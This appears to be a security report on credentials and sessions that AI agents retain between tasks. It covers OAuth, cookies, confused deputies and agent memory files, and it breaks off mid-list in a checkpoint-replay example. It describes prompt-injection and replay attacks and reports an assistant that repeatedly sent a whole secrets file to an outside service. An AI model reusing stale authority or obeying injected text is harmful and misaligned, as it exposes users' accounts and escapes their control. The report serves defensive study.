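# Credentials and Login Sessions That AI Agents Keep Between Tasks

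## Credentials, sessions and the separation of tasks

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, together with the software that runs its tool calls. Many of the tasks people give agents require a login, such as reading mail, booking travel or changing an entry in a company system. For these, the agent needs a credential, which is any data that proves an identity or a permission to a service, such as a password, key, cookie or token. Logging in is slow and often needs the user's help, so agent software commonly keeps the resulting cookie or token, and the agent starts its next task already logged in. What the agent can do then depends on its earlier tasks as well as the current request.

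In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant on Monday to correct one record on a payroll site. The assistant logs in with the user's account, makes the correction and reports back, but nobody logs out. On Tuesday the user asks the same assistant to summarise a supplier's web page. While reading that page, the assistant can still open the payroll site, which will treat it as the user. The user did not ask for this access on Tuesday and may well not know about it.

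### Authentication, authorization and the things that prove them

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it requests. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished the two in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), defining authorization as granting access to a principal, the party that holds authority and answers for its use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to agents, pointing out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a particular request.

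If the assistant opened the payroll site using Tuesday's access, authentication would succeed because the login is genuine, and the site's authorization check would succeed because the user is allowed to edit payroll records. But the site has no information about tasks, so it can't check whether the user wanted the assistant to use payroll for this one.

The oldest of the common credentials is the password, a secret string that works until somebody changes it and usually opens the whole account. Cookies came with the web. HTTP, the web's protocol, is mostly stateless, meaning it treats each request on its own, so without cookies a site would have to ask for the password again at the next click. After login, the site sends the browser a string, and the browser returns it with later requests, which lets the server keep a session going. Barth (2011) specified this mechanism in a standard for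 cookies.

Passwords and ordinary login cookies are bearer credentials: they work for whoever holds them. So do the static keys that many services issue to programs. With such a key, Surapani and colleagues note, the service cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised one. (Proof of possession, which makes the sender also sign with a bound key, addresses the copying of tokens.)

### One OAuth login, from consent to the first call

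Access tokens, refresh tokens and scopes come from OAuth, the usual way for a user to let one piece of software reach data held by another. Before OAuth, the user gave the outside application a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text, and gained far more access than it needed, for as long as the password lasted. The user could not revoke one application's access without revoking access for all of them. A break-in at any application exposed the password and all the data it protected.

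OAuth gives the application a credential of its own. The application is the client, the service holding the data is the resource server, and an authorization server issues the tokens. An agent that calls outside services is a client in just this sense, as South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, observes, so the same steps apply to it. Suppose an assistant wants to read its user's calendar:

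1. The assistant sends the user's browser to the authorization server. The link carries the assistant's identifier, the access it wants, a return address and a value called the state.
2. The authorization server authenticates the user, perhaps by password, perhaps by a cookie from an earlier login, and obtains the user's decision on the request.
3. If the user agrees, the server sends the browser back to the return address with an authorization code and the same state value. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
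4. The assistant sends the code directly to the authorization server, together with the return address and, where it has one, its own client credential. The server checks that it issued this code to this client.
5. The server replies with an access token and, if it chooses, a refresh token. In Hardt's sample reply the access token lasts 3,600 seconds.
6. The assistant makes its first call to the calendar's API (the interface a service offers to programs) and attaches the access token. The calendar service validates the token and returns the appointments.

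An hour later, the calendar service rejects the access token as expired. The assistant sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token with the same or narrower access. It never sends the refresh token to the calendar service, so fewer places could leak it. The user takes no part in this exchange. They consented once, in step 2, for whatever reason they had at the time, and the assistant can keep its access for as long as the authorization server accepts the refresh token.

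The token's scope limits that access through a list of strings whose meanings the authorization server defines. The server may grant less than the client asked for, and must then report the difference. Scopes are an improvement on passwords, but they describe kinds of access. For example, the scope "email.send", discussed by Surapani and colleagues, does not specify the recipient or the task. If someone lets an assistant read a calendar to plan one trip, the token does not restrict the assistant to that purpose.

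### Three things called a session

People use "session" for at least three things here, each with its own start and end, so a session may not match a single task or the lifetime of a credential.

| Session | Who keeps it | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login session | The service, such as the payroll site | A successful login | Logout, expiry or revocation |
| Agent session | The agent's software | A new conversation or run | The close of that conversation or run |
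| Gateway session | A gateway, a service outside the agent's control through which its requests pass | A record of the user, agent and task | A time limit or an explicit close |

A login session is the period in which a service accepts requests based on an earlier login. Monday's correction might take ten minutes while the payroll site keeps its session open for a day, so the session outlasts the task. Conversely, South notes that long-running tasks may outlast their first access tokens and need new ones along the way.

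An agent session is one continuous conversation or run. It would contain two tasks if the user asked for the payroll correction and the supplier summary in the same conversation. A long task could also stop overnight and resume in a new session. Closing the conversation does not by itself end the login to the payroll site, because the site sets its own timeout and receives no signal that the conversation has closed.

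The gateway session comes closest to matching a single task, since its record includes one, but the record can stay open after the task ends. If a gateway gives Monday's task an hour and the assistant finishes in ten minutes, the record stays open for another fifty minutes unless somebody reports that the work is done.

### Task separation

What one wants, then, is a condition stated in terms of tasks. Write G(t) for the grant for task t: the set of actions on particular resources that a user or administrator allowed for that task. Write C(t) for the authority usable while t runs: every action on every resource that some service would accept from the agent between the start and the end of t, by way of any credential, open connection or inherited setting within its reach. Task separation holds for t when

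C(t) ⊆ G(t)

that is, when everything the agent could do during the task is something that somebody granted for the task. C(t) resembles what Saltzer and Schroeder call a domain, the set of objects that a principal can currently access directly.

The condition concerns what the agent can do. If the assistant spends Tuesday summarising the supplier's page and never accesses payroll, no harm follows, but separation has still failed because the user was relying on the assistant's behaviour.

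Monday's grant covers opening one record and correcting it, but the login gives the agent everything the user's account permits on the payroll site, which might include every other record and the payment runs. C(t) therefore exceeds G(t) on Monday, before any authority has persisted from an earlier task. Tuesday's grant covers fetching a public page and writing a summary, while C(t) also includes the whole payroll account. This excess is retained authority, meaning authority from an earlier task that is still usable in a later one. Ending the login session on Monday evening would remove Tuesday's excess, but removing Monday's requires a narrower credential.

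Task separation is close to least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder state as the rule that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argue that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse arises. But least privilege compares usable authority with what the job needs, whereas task separation compares it with what somebody granted. If a user carelessly approves the entire payroll site for one correction, G(t) is large, and separation can hold for that task even though least privilege fails. If a task turns out to need something outside its grant, the agent must stop and get a wider grant to maintain separation, however useful the extra access would be.

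Least privilege also depends on what the system counts as a separate holder of authority. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that systems built on access control lists, which record who may use each resource, tend in practice to give authority to whole user accounts, so every program a user starts receives the user's full authority. They want each running instance of a program to hold its own authority. An assistant that uses one browser profile for Monday's and Tuesday's tasks has the same problem between tasks, because a single profile holds the authority for both.

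Complete mediation, another principle from the 1975 paper, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder add that designers should be sceptical of proposals to gain speed by remembering the result of an authority check, and must update remembered results when authority changes. A login cookie is one such remembered result. Services can update it when they learn of a change, for instance when an employee leaves or resets a password. The end of a task also changes authority, but the user or the agent's software determines when that happens, and ordinarily nobody tells the service.

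### The confused deputy and ambient authority

Excess authority does the most damage when someone other than its owner can control how it is used. Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, using a story he calls nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it a licence to write files there so that it could record statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing information was lost.

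Hardy looks for the faulty line of code and does not find one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it, and became wrong later, when somebody added the licence. His diagnosis is that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its licence and the user who invoked it, and had no way to state which one it meant to use for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call by which a program could switch between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two, and files were not the only thing under protection. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable references that both name a resource and authorize its use, so that a user who names a file has to supply the authority along with it. (He worked for a company that had built an operating system on that principle.)

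Miller and colleagues trace the difficulty to ambient authority, which is authority that a user exercises without selecting it. When a Unix program tries to open a file, it presents no particular credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program runs under. They compare this to a door that opens by itself for the right person. A login cookie works the same way, since the browser attaches it to the request without anyone choosing it. According to Surapani and colleagues, delegation without a defined scope gives an AI agent ambient authority that it can reuse across tasks.

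Separate keys help only if the holder uses them carefully. Miller and colleagues warn that a program that tries every key it holds can still become a confused deputy. They recommend labelling each key with its purpose on receipt. For an agent, the useful label would be the task the key is meant for.

Task separation leaves the assistant with no payroll access to misuse on Tuesday, but it does not eliminate confused deputies. If the hostile text had appeared in Monday's task, it might have led the assistant to enter a wrong figure in the record it was there to correct, which the grant would have allowed.

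### Two older compromises: sudo and the browser cookie

People made this trade-off long before agents existed. The Unix command sudo runs a single command with another account's rights, usually the administrator's, after asking for a password. Asking every time would be tiresome, so a successful check stays valid for five minutes by default, or fifteen on some Linux systems, and normally only in the terminal where the user typed the password. The user can also end this period early with a command. Until it ends, however, a second sudo command runs without a prompt, even if it comes from a script that the user pasted in without reading. Sudo limits the retained authority by time and usually by terminal, but not to the task for which the user typed the password.

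Browser cookies are less strict, which has exposed the web to cross-site request forgery. Suppose a user logs in to a payroll site and later opens an unrelated page in the same browser. That page automatically submits a hidden form to the payroll site. In the classic form of the attack, the browser adds the payroll cookie, so the site receives what looks like an ordinary request from a logged-in user. The browser is the confused deputy because it attaches the user's authority to an action chosen by the attacker. The IETF's *Seeking feedback on Security Considerations* contains an early draft of the cookie standard's security advice. The draft discusses cookie logins under the heading "Ambient Authority" and advises servers that use cookies for security to add a second form of authentication.

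The widely adopted defences check where a request came from. A site puts an unpredictable value into its own forms, where pages on other sites cannot read it, and rejects submissions without it. Browsers can withhold cookies from requests that other sites start. The state value in the OAuth login above serves the same purpose, and Hardt recommends it for that reason.

These defences rest on the assumption that an outside page can make the browser send a request but cannot make it use the payroll site as a person would. An agent weakens this assumption because it chooses its actions by reading text. According to South, a button click or a submitted form in conventional software is a clear and auditable sign of intent, whereas an agent has to work out what its user wants from prose, documents, images or a forwarded email thread. Suppose the supplier's page on Tuesday contains a sentence telling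 the reader to look up a bank account number in payroll. If the assistant takes that as an instruction (prompt injection), it can open the payroll site in the ordinary way, load the real form with the real hidden value in it, read the number and copy it elsewhere. The anti-forgery check passes because the request came from the site's own page.

Even without hostile text, an assistant might decide that payroll data would improve the supplier summary. Letting sudo or a browser remember a password briefly is tolerable partly because the person at the keyboard picks most of the next actions, whereas with an agent the model picks them. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat the model's proposed call as an input to the authorization decision, and require something other than the model to decide whether this user allowed the call for this task. On Tuesday, nothing makes that decision before the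 browser attaches Monday's cookie and the payroll site responds.

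## Where an agent keeps its logins after a task ends

After an agent logs in to a payroll system on Monday, that login may remain stored in several places at once. The password could be in the conversation text, a cookie could be in the browser, and a copy of either could be in a note the agent saved for later. An agent's authentication state is everything that lets it act as logged in without logging in again, and the parts of that state end at different times.

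In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on what they kept from earlier interactions. They place API tokens, OAuth scopes, device-access grants and live connections in a category called tool and credential state, which they insist is not memory. A new conversation is roughly a fresh start for what the model remembers, but the agent can still use a token from an earlier task if its software keeps attaching the token to requests.

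A credential stops being usable when the agent loses its last copy or the service stops accepting it. Deleting a file removes one copy. Expiry disables every copy, as does revocation, which invalidates a credential before it expires.

### The conversation and the notes saved from it

The model's context is the text it receives at each step, including the user's messages, the pages it has opened and the output of its tools. A credential enters the context when a user pastes a password or a command prints one. The model can then copy the credential into any later tool call in that conversation, but a new conversation starts without this text.

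Much of the same text is also saved to disk, because agent software often saves transcripts and many agents write notes for their own future use. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, studied OpenClaw, an agent that runs continuously on its user's own computer, and two variants of it. These agents keep long-term memory in plain-text files and reload them at every start. Niu and colleagues found that the designs lack redaction and access control for both these files and the logs. If the assistant notes the payroll password on Monday, a conversation on Tuesday can start with the password already in its context.

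Niu and colleagues wrote 406 test tasks and ran each with the real agent software in a fresh container, an isolated copy of a system. They put dummy credentials with unique marks in the container. After each run, a program searched for the marks in nine output channels, including the agent's replies, outgoing messages, memory files and log. In one category of tasks, the agent writes to memory as a side effect of ordinary work for an honest user. In another, a harmless later request leads the agent to open its own log, where the software has recorded a credential. In the 146 tasks about data leaving the agent, OpenClaw leaked data in 8% with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 68% with GPT-5.4.

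A separate group of 60 tasks tested whether planted text or altered settings would survive a restart and influence the next conversation. On OpenClaw, attack success rates ranged from 10% with Opus 4.6 to 78% with GPT-5.1-Codex. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested. A more careful model may well decline to repeat a password it finds in its notes, but the password stays in the file. SeClaw, the variant with the most added defences, has auditing and rollback for memory, but these lowered the success rate of memory attacks by only about one percentage point.

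### Files, environment variables and keyrings

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) counts user credentials among the components an agent uses across tasks, and notes that developers commonly keep them in a file named .env, a plain list of names and values. Any tool the user installs inherits the agent's access to the file system, so it can read this file. The tool typically does not receive the user's request unless the agent passes it along, so a small formatting tool could read every credential in the file without any information about the task.

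Agent software also saves credentials in files that weren't meant to hold them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs a command. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. Apiiro, an application security company, found public copies of this file in 103,617 GitHub projects, and the copies in 1,994 of those projects (about 2%) contained secrets. The rate may be higher or lower in private copies.

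Developers also put keys in instruction files, the text files that contain a project's rules for a coding agent. Radware's *The New .env* reports that these files contained live passwords or keys in hundreds of public projects. The agent reads the files whenever it works on the project, so each new conversation can put the key back into its context.

Environment variables are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. If a developer sets an access token as an environment variable in a terminal window and launches an agent there, the agent receives the token and, by default, passes it to the commands it runs. When a process exits, its copy disappears, but the terminal keeps the original and will pass it to the next agent. Many developers also set these variables in a startup file that runs at every login.

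An agent can find logins in both files and environment variables, as a case in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* shows. The security company NordLayer used its monitoring product to observe a quality assurance engineer who had asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a GitLab access token in an environment file that also contained production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. Afterwards the assistant acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

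This is a single case, and the vendor does not name the company. Still, no attacker was involved, and the assistant did not need to remember the file between sessions because the instructions led it back there every time. The assistant needed only one token to review the changes, but it could also have accessed production systems and staff records. Each time it read the file, it sent another copy outside the company, so deleting the file in the third week would not have undone the exposure.

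A keyring is the operating system's encrypted store for secrets, and a credential helper is a small program that hands a stored credential to a command-line tool when the tool needs one. Both protect better than a plain file if somebody steals the disk. They do much less against an agent that runs under the user's own account, since the agent can usually call the same tools and helpers as the user. (A coding agent may similarly inherit a login from the editor in which it runs.)

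According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, the agent uses GitHub's ordinary command-line program unless an administrator chooses otherwise. The program looks for a token first in the environment and then in the user's keyring or settings, so an agent can act through a login that its user made months earlier for other work. Logging out through the program removes a local copy of the token but does not revoke it at GitHub. A token in the environment remains after the logout and still takes precedence.

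### The browser profile

A browser profile is the folder where a browser keeps cookies, saved passwords and other site data. The website writes the login cookie, and any agent that later uses the profile can use that cookie to act on the site.

The logins available to an agent depend on its design. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that run as extensions in the user's own browser, agents that open a clean browser on the same machine, and agents that use a remote browser. An extension inherits every login active in the user's browser. A clean browser starts with none, although the user or the agent can log in during the task. A remote browser has no access to the user's machine, but some services, including OpenAI's Operator at the time, let the user log in there and keep the login for later sessions.

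A clean or remote browser protects the logins that the user made elsewhere, but it separates tasks from each other only if the software discards the profile after each task. A profile that starts clean and stays in use for a month will collect a login from every site that needed one, which could include a payroll site.

Closing the browser normally deletes cookies that have no expiry date, unless the browser restores its previous session when it next starts. Cookies with an expiry date remain until that date. Deleting a cookie removes only the browser's copy. The login session stays open at the service, so another copy of the cookie would still work. Logging out is more thorough if the site also deletes the session from its server, as well-built sites do.

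### Refresh tokens, running processes and open connections

OpenClaw renews its GitHub access with a refresh token, much as the assistant did with the calendar. The user enters a one-time code on a GitHub page and approves the access, and OpenClaw's central process, the Gateway, stores the resulting tokens. (This Gateway runs the agent's tools, unlike gateways outside the agent's control, which can also store tokens.) The access token expires after about eight hours, and OpenClaw replaces it before then. Someone who has copied only the access token can therefore use it for about eight hours at most, while the agent keeps its access until GitHub rejects the refresh token or somebody disconnects the account.

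In one mode, OpenClaw obtains a short-lived token for the configured repositories to perform certain reads. The request must revoke the token and finish cleaning up before it returns private content. This mode covers only foreground reads, while shell commands and background work use the longer-lived login.

Running processes also keep credentials. A command that OpenClaw has started keeps the token it received at launch until it exits, even if the stored profile disappears before then. An agent with an open connection may no longer need the credential at all. Many databases check a password only when a client connects, so a connection opened on Monday can still accept queries on Tuesday, after an administrator has changed the password. The same is true of SSH, the usual way to open a command line on another machine. SSH can also keep one authenticated connection open for later commands to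 share.

OpenClaw warns that changing the setting for an agent's GitHub account "is not immediate credential revocation". If an administrator switches an agent from account A to account B, new runs use B, but runs that OpenClaw had already admitted and commands that are still running continue to use A. The files with A's credentials stay on disk until the Gateway next restarts, and even then the cleanup skips any directory whose identity it cannot read.

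A's credentials may remain available in two other ways. The setting covers GitHub's command-line program and the author name on changes, but for local commands it does not replace the credentials that an existing repository uses to send and fetch code. If the repository was set up with A's key, the agent can keep sending code as A. Also, according to OpenClaw, its profiles do not isolate processes run by the same operating-system user from one another. A command in B's run with unrestricted access to the machine could therefore open A's files before the restart. To end A's access at noon, the administrator would have to revoke the token at GitHub.

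### What clears each place

| Place | What writes it | What can read it later | What ends it | Does a new conversation clear it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's context | User messages and tool output | The model, for the rest of the conversation | A new conversation | Yes |
| Long-term memory and transcripts | The agent or its software | Later conversations, and programs with file access | Deletion, or revocation of the credential | No |
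| Files such as .env and saved settings | Developers, and agents that save approved commands | The agent, its tools and the user's other programs | Deletion of every copy, or revocation | No |
| Environment variables | The terminal or program that launches the agent | The agent and the commands it starts | Exit of every process with a copy, or revocation | No |
| Keyrings and credential helpers | An earlier command-line login | Programs that run as the same user | Local logout, expiry or revocation | No |
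| Browser profile | A website, after login | Any agent that uses the profile | Logout, expiry or revocation | No |
| Refresh tokens | An authorization server, after consent | The software that manages the connection | Expiry or revocation | No |
| Running processes and open connections | The launch of a command or the opening of a connection | The process, and anything that can send it commands | Process exit or a closed connection | No |

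Developers could have their software stop all running commands, open an empty browser profile and give the agent a bare environment whenever a user starts a new conversation. Unless they build that in, starting a new conversation changes only what the model can see.

An agent can also use a login kept in one place to replace one removed from another. Suppose the assistant took the payroll password from an .env file on Monday. Logging out that evening ends the session, but on Tuesday the assistant can read the file and log in again without asking anyone. Logging out removes the excess authority only if the assistant cannot log in again by itself. Restoring an agent from a saved checkpoint carries a similar risk. Ding and colleagues cite work on a system called ACR-Fence, which found that a restored agent words its repeated requests slightly differently. The service may then treat a repeated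 request as new and let the agent use authority it had already used up.

### How common retained access is

Most figures on this come from companies that sell access-control products. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, presents a survey by 1Password, which makes a password manager. The online survey ran from 26 May to 3 June 2026 and covered 1,000 full-time employees of American firms with at least 250 staff, half in IT or security and half in development or engineering. Among the developers, 40% said they grant agents persistent access to systems or credentials, meaning nobody revokes it when a task is complete.

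That percentage is based on self-reports from about 500 people. The figure does not distinguish standing access to a test database from standing access to customer records. 1Password later gave the same figure for "technical employees", which could also include the IT and security half of the respondents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* adds that 46% of the developers run agents in production, so some of the persistent access may belong to experiments. When asked how they handle secrets in general, 27% of the developers said they store some in an environment file, and 24% said they write some directly into code, scripts or configuration files.

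Another vendor, Arrakis Security, analysed thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. Nineteen percent used keys or tokens that were part of the agent's configuration and never expired.

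An agent that produces a quarterly report would count as dormant for one month in every three under the 60-day measure, so 44% is the safer estimate of agents that people have forgotten. Arrakis's customers may also differ from other companies, since a firm with many untracked agents has more reason to buy such a product. Credentials stored by dormant agents can still be misused. Outsiders could start about a quarter of these agents, with all their old access, by sending a request to a web address that did not check for a signature.

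Token Security, which sells identity management for agents, has a higher figure for a narrower group. It found that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used since their creation, although their credentials still worked. Its chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, discusses the finding in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026). In a survey Token Security commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. All these companies benefit from alarming numbers, and their percentages are not comparable because they measured different things. The companies agree, however, that access commonly continues after the work has stopped.

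### Why builders keep logins

If an assistant that sorts mail every hour stored no login state, its user would have to sign in every hour, and most users would soon give up on it. Many services also require multi-factor authentication, a second proof such as a code on the user's phone. Giving the agent access to that second factor would largely defeat its purpose. The obvious solution is for the builder to have the user sign in once and store what the service returns.

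A network administrator surveyed by 1Password said that a major outage at a mid-sized company began when an agent used an expired credential, and that the cause took a very long time to trace because the company kept almost no audit trail for non-human accounts. In the same survey, 38% of respondents reported disruptions or delays from credential problems such as expiry and revocation, and 34% reported credentials that people had failed to replace or had left active longer than intended. Because an expired credential stops somebody's work the same day, while one that outlives its task may cause no trouble for years, a builder who has been through an outage will be inclined to choose the longer lifetime.

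Token Security found that 51% of the external actions of agentic chatbots use fixed credentials written into the configuration instead of OAuth. Apelblat says this is because a fixed key is the fastest way to get a demonstration working, and because the business users who set up many of these agents know passwords and API keys but not OAuth. Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, says that when an agent falls out of use, nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns the agent.

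Published research offers builders little help with this. Ding and colleagues found that the literature usually treats credentials as configuration to set up once, and that almost none of it covers retiring a token when the authority behind it has lapsed. Only 72 of the 435 works they collected address authority at all. They describe the collection as a map of a chosen area, not a full census, and it covers research papers more than commercial products, whose engineers may have solved some of these problems without publishing.

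Retention is hardest to avoid when an agent runs on a schedule. If an agent reconciles invoices at three in the morning, no user is awake to sign in or approve a prompt. Ding and colleagues include the conditions that start such a run in the agent's persistent state, and point out that an action somebody authorized last week may no longer be permitted today. A quarterly job can run three months after it was approved, and the employee who approved it may have changed departments by then. The agent still needs a working credential when the job starts, so the builder must either store one for those three months or have another system supply it at run time.

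## How a later task comes to use earlier authority

If an agent never loses a login, each new task starts with everything that the earlier tasks left behind. Number the tasks in order. When no credential expires and nobody revokes one, the authority usable during task t is the union of all the grants so far:

C(t) = G(1) ∪ G(2) ∪ … ∪ G(t)

This estimate is low because it assumes that each login gives access to exactly what the user granted, but the payroll login gives access to much more.

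Suppose an agent is granted three new permissions for each task, one to read some records, one to write somewhere and one to search an index, and keeps them all. During its tenth task it can use 30 permissions. The grant for that task covers three, so the other 27 are excess.

The number of ways an agent can combine its permissions grows faster than the number of permissions. An agent that holds ten grants, one for each task, can read under any of them and write what it has read under any of them, which makes 100 combinations. In ten of these, the reading and writing belong to the same task. The other 90 connect two tasks that nobody meant to connect, such as reading from payroll and writing to a supplier's portal. For n tasks there are n(n − 1) such combinations, so twenty tasks would allow 380.

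Real tasks overlap, since many use the same mail account, and most logins expire eventually. Expiry limits the excess permissions but doesn't eliminate them. If every login lasted for its own task and the next two, the tenth task would still run with nine permissions, six of them excess, and six cross-task pairs.

The pairs matter because both halves can be legitimate while the combination is not. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate property called data isolation, which requires that whenever an agent passes data to a tool, the data's source has permission to send it to that destination. Checking that the agent may read from the source and write to the destination is not enough.

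An agent may hold an old permission for months and never use it. It can use one because it chooses a tool that relies on it, because users get mixed up, or because it follows instructions in hostile text. It can also use a permission after the decision behind it has lapsed.

### The agent uses whichever login works

Often the tool an agent runs, rather than the agent itself, selects the login, and the task doesn't affect which one it selects. GitHub's command-line program works this way.

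Gabriel Huang (2026), in *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*, describes a test he ran in February 2026. He kept OpenClaw running day and night on a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, and gave it a GitHub token for the one repository it was to work on. He also used the code editor VS Code to work on the same machine over SSH. As a precaution, he had switched off the setting that lets a remote machine borrow the user's SSH keys. The test went as follows:

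1. Huang connected VS Code to the Pi and started a background program inside tmux, a tool that keeps a terminal running after the user disconnects. Then he disconnected the editor.
2. Over WhatsApp, he asked OpenClaw to restart the program through that terminal, and it did.
3. He asked OpenClaw to clone (that is, download) an unrelated private repository from the same terminal. Git, the program that fetches code, tried to reach a local connection point that VS Code had set up for passing on GitHub logins. Nothing answered there, and the clone failed.
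4. Later he reconnected VS Code to do some other debugging and repeated the request. This time the clone succeeded, and OpenClaw listed the repository's files.

The agent's token and settings stayed the same between the two attempts. The terminal still had the address of the connection point from when the editor first connected, and any process under Huang's user account could use it while the editor was connected. Huang traces the login to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant he had signed in to from the editor. The editor's logs confirmed that the borrowed SSH keys he had worried about were not used.

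Huang's test shows that C(t) can grow during an agent's work while G(t) stays the same. The narrow token gave no protection because a broad login had appeared beside it. An agent that met an authentication error at ten o'clock and tried again at eleven would get in, and nothing in the output would indicate that its authority had changed. Huang asked for both clones himself, so the test is not evidence that OpenClaw looks for other people's logins. The login also belonged to a live editor and was not left over from an earlier agent task.

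Huang suggests running agents on a separate machine, or signing out of Copilot on any machine that an agent uses. Neither is convenient.

An agent may also widen its own task. Siu and colleagues give the example of a cooking assistant asked to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe recommends a particular pan, so the assistant starts browsing cookware and puts a skillet in the cart without being asked. An assistant that drifts like this can reach only the grocery shop if it started with a fresh set of logins, but it may be able to reach the user's bank as well if it has kept a month's worth of them.

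### A later user receives an earlier user's access

In another example from Siu and colleagues, a cooking assistant stores User A's grocery budget in one session and mentions it to User B in another. A login can leak between users in the same way as this data.

Suppose a small company shares one assistant through a chat channel. Anna, who runs payroll, signs in to the payroll site so that the assistant can correct a record. An hour later Ben, who has no payroll account, asks the assistant what the company spends on salaries. If the software keeps one browser profile for the whole channel, the browser sends Anna's cookie with the new request, the payroll site treats the request as hers, and Ben gets his answer. Ben may mean no harm, and may not even know that the figures came from a site he isn't allowed to open.

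The assistant is a confused deputy here because it opens a site for Ben that he isn't allowed to open himself. Siu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which somebody set up the agent with administrative access to a personnel database. Here, the agent got access to payroll through Anna's sign-in, not an administrator's decision, and kept it after she left the conversation. Ding and colleagues call this cross-user leakage and observe that agents that start afresh for each task avoid it only because their permissions reset.

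These examples are all hypothetical, but the best-known list of agent risks includes the problem they illustrate. The list comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, and the entry is called Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking inherited credentials and access.

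A 2025 draft of the entry, which contributors discussed in GitHub's *Update ASI03_Privilege_Compromise.md*, gives more detail under the name "memory-based privilege retention". It describes agents that cache credentials, keys and sensitive data from earlier tasks in session memory to maintain context and improve performance. If the software does not separate or clear that memory between tasks or users, an attacker in a later, less trusted session can write prompts that lead the agent to reuse the cached credentials or reveal what it processed before. *OWASP ASI03*, a guide to the entry from the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists the same pattern, so the idea seems to have stayed in the entry after editing.

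The draft describes a deliberate attacker, whereas Ben only asked a question. It also combines two failures that need different remedies. Keeping a password out of the model's context would stop the agent from revealing it, but the agent could still use Anna's login through the browser.

### Authority outlasts the decision behind it

Ding and colleagues name two ways stored credentials go wrong over time. A token can outlive the consent that justified it, or a scope granted for one operation can be used for another. The OWASP draft treats leftover temporary permissions as a separate risk and attributes them to poor session cleanup, bugs in the code that removes roles, and overly long timeouts. In one of its scenarios, an agent has raised permissions during nightly maintenance. An attacker manipulates the agent's task queue to extend the maintenance window past its scheduled end, and uses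 the extra time to install a backdoor.

Ending a permission on time may not be enough to keep a later task from using it, because agent software can restore an earlier state. Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the conversation or working files that a user can return to after a mistake or a crash. Going back to a checkpoint does not return the services that the agent has called to their earlier state. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can revive authority that the agent has already used up.

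Zheng and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks an agent to delete a customer's data after a lawful request. A manager approves, and the agent receives a token that is good for one deletion. After the agent uses the token to delete the data, the employee rewinds the agent to the moment just after the approval. The agent again has the token and has no memory of using it, so the employee tells it to delete a different customer's data. This works if the service checks only that the token's signature is genuine, but not if the service keeps a list of used tokens. In their tests, both attempts at reuse succeeded with the signature check alone, and the service rejected every attempt when it kept a list.

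Two attempts is a tiny sample, and the services were simulations. But the result hardly depends on the agent, because a signature is still valid the second time it is used. Zheng and colleagues also cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secrets store, in which single-use tokens reappeared after someone restored a snapshot.

Zheng and colleagues tested repeated payments in the same setup, with Claude Code running on the open model Qwen3-32B. The simulated bank rejected any transfer that reused a reference number. After each restore, the model made up a new reference number, so the bank paid again in all ten trials. In ten trials without a restore, there were no duplicate payments. The defence that gives the paper its name would have a second model compare each call after a restore with a log of earlier calls, but they had not built it.

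Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, got two payments from one approval in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. Their more surprising attack used Cline, a coding agent. A user asks Cline to prepare a mailbox migration by trying changes on a disposable test mailbox and inspecting the real one without altering it. The mail service records which mailbox is active and applies each new rule to it. The attacker controls a separate service that checks compatibility.

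1. Cline selects the test mailbox and gets a forwarding rule ready. The software saves a checkpoint, and then Cline creates the rule on the test mailbox, as intended.
2. Cline selects the real mailbox for the compatibility check. This makes the real mailbox the active one.
3. The attacker's service causes an error. The user restores Cline's task history to the checkpoint, where the forwarding rule is still waiting.
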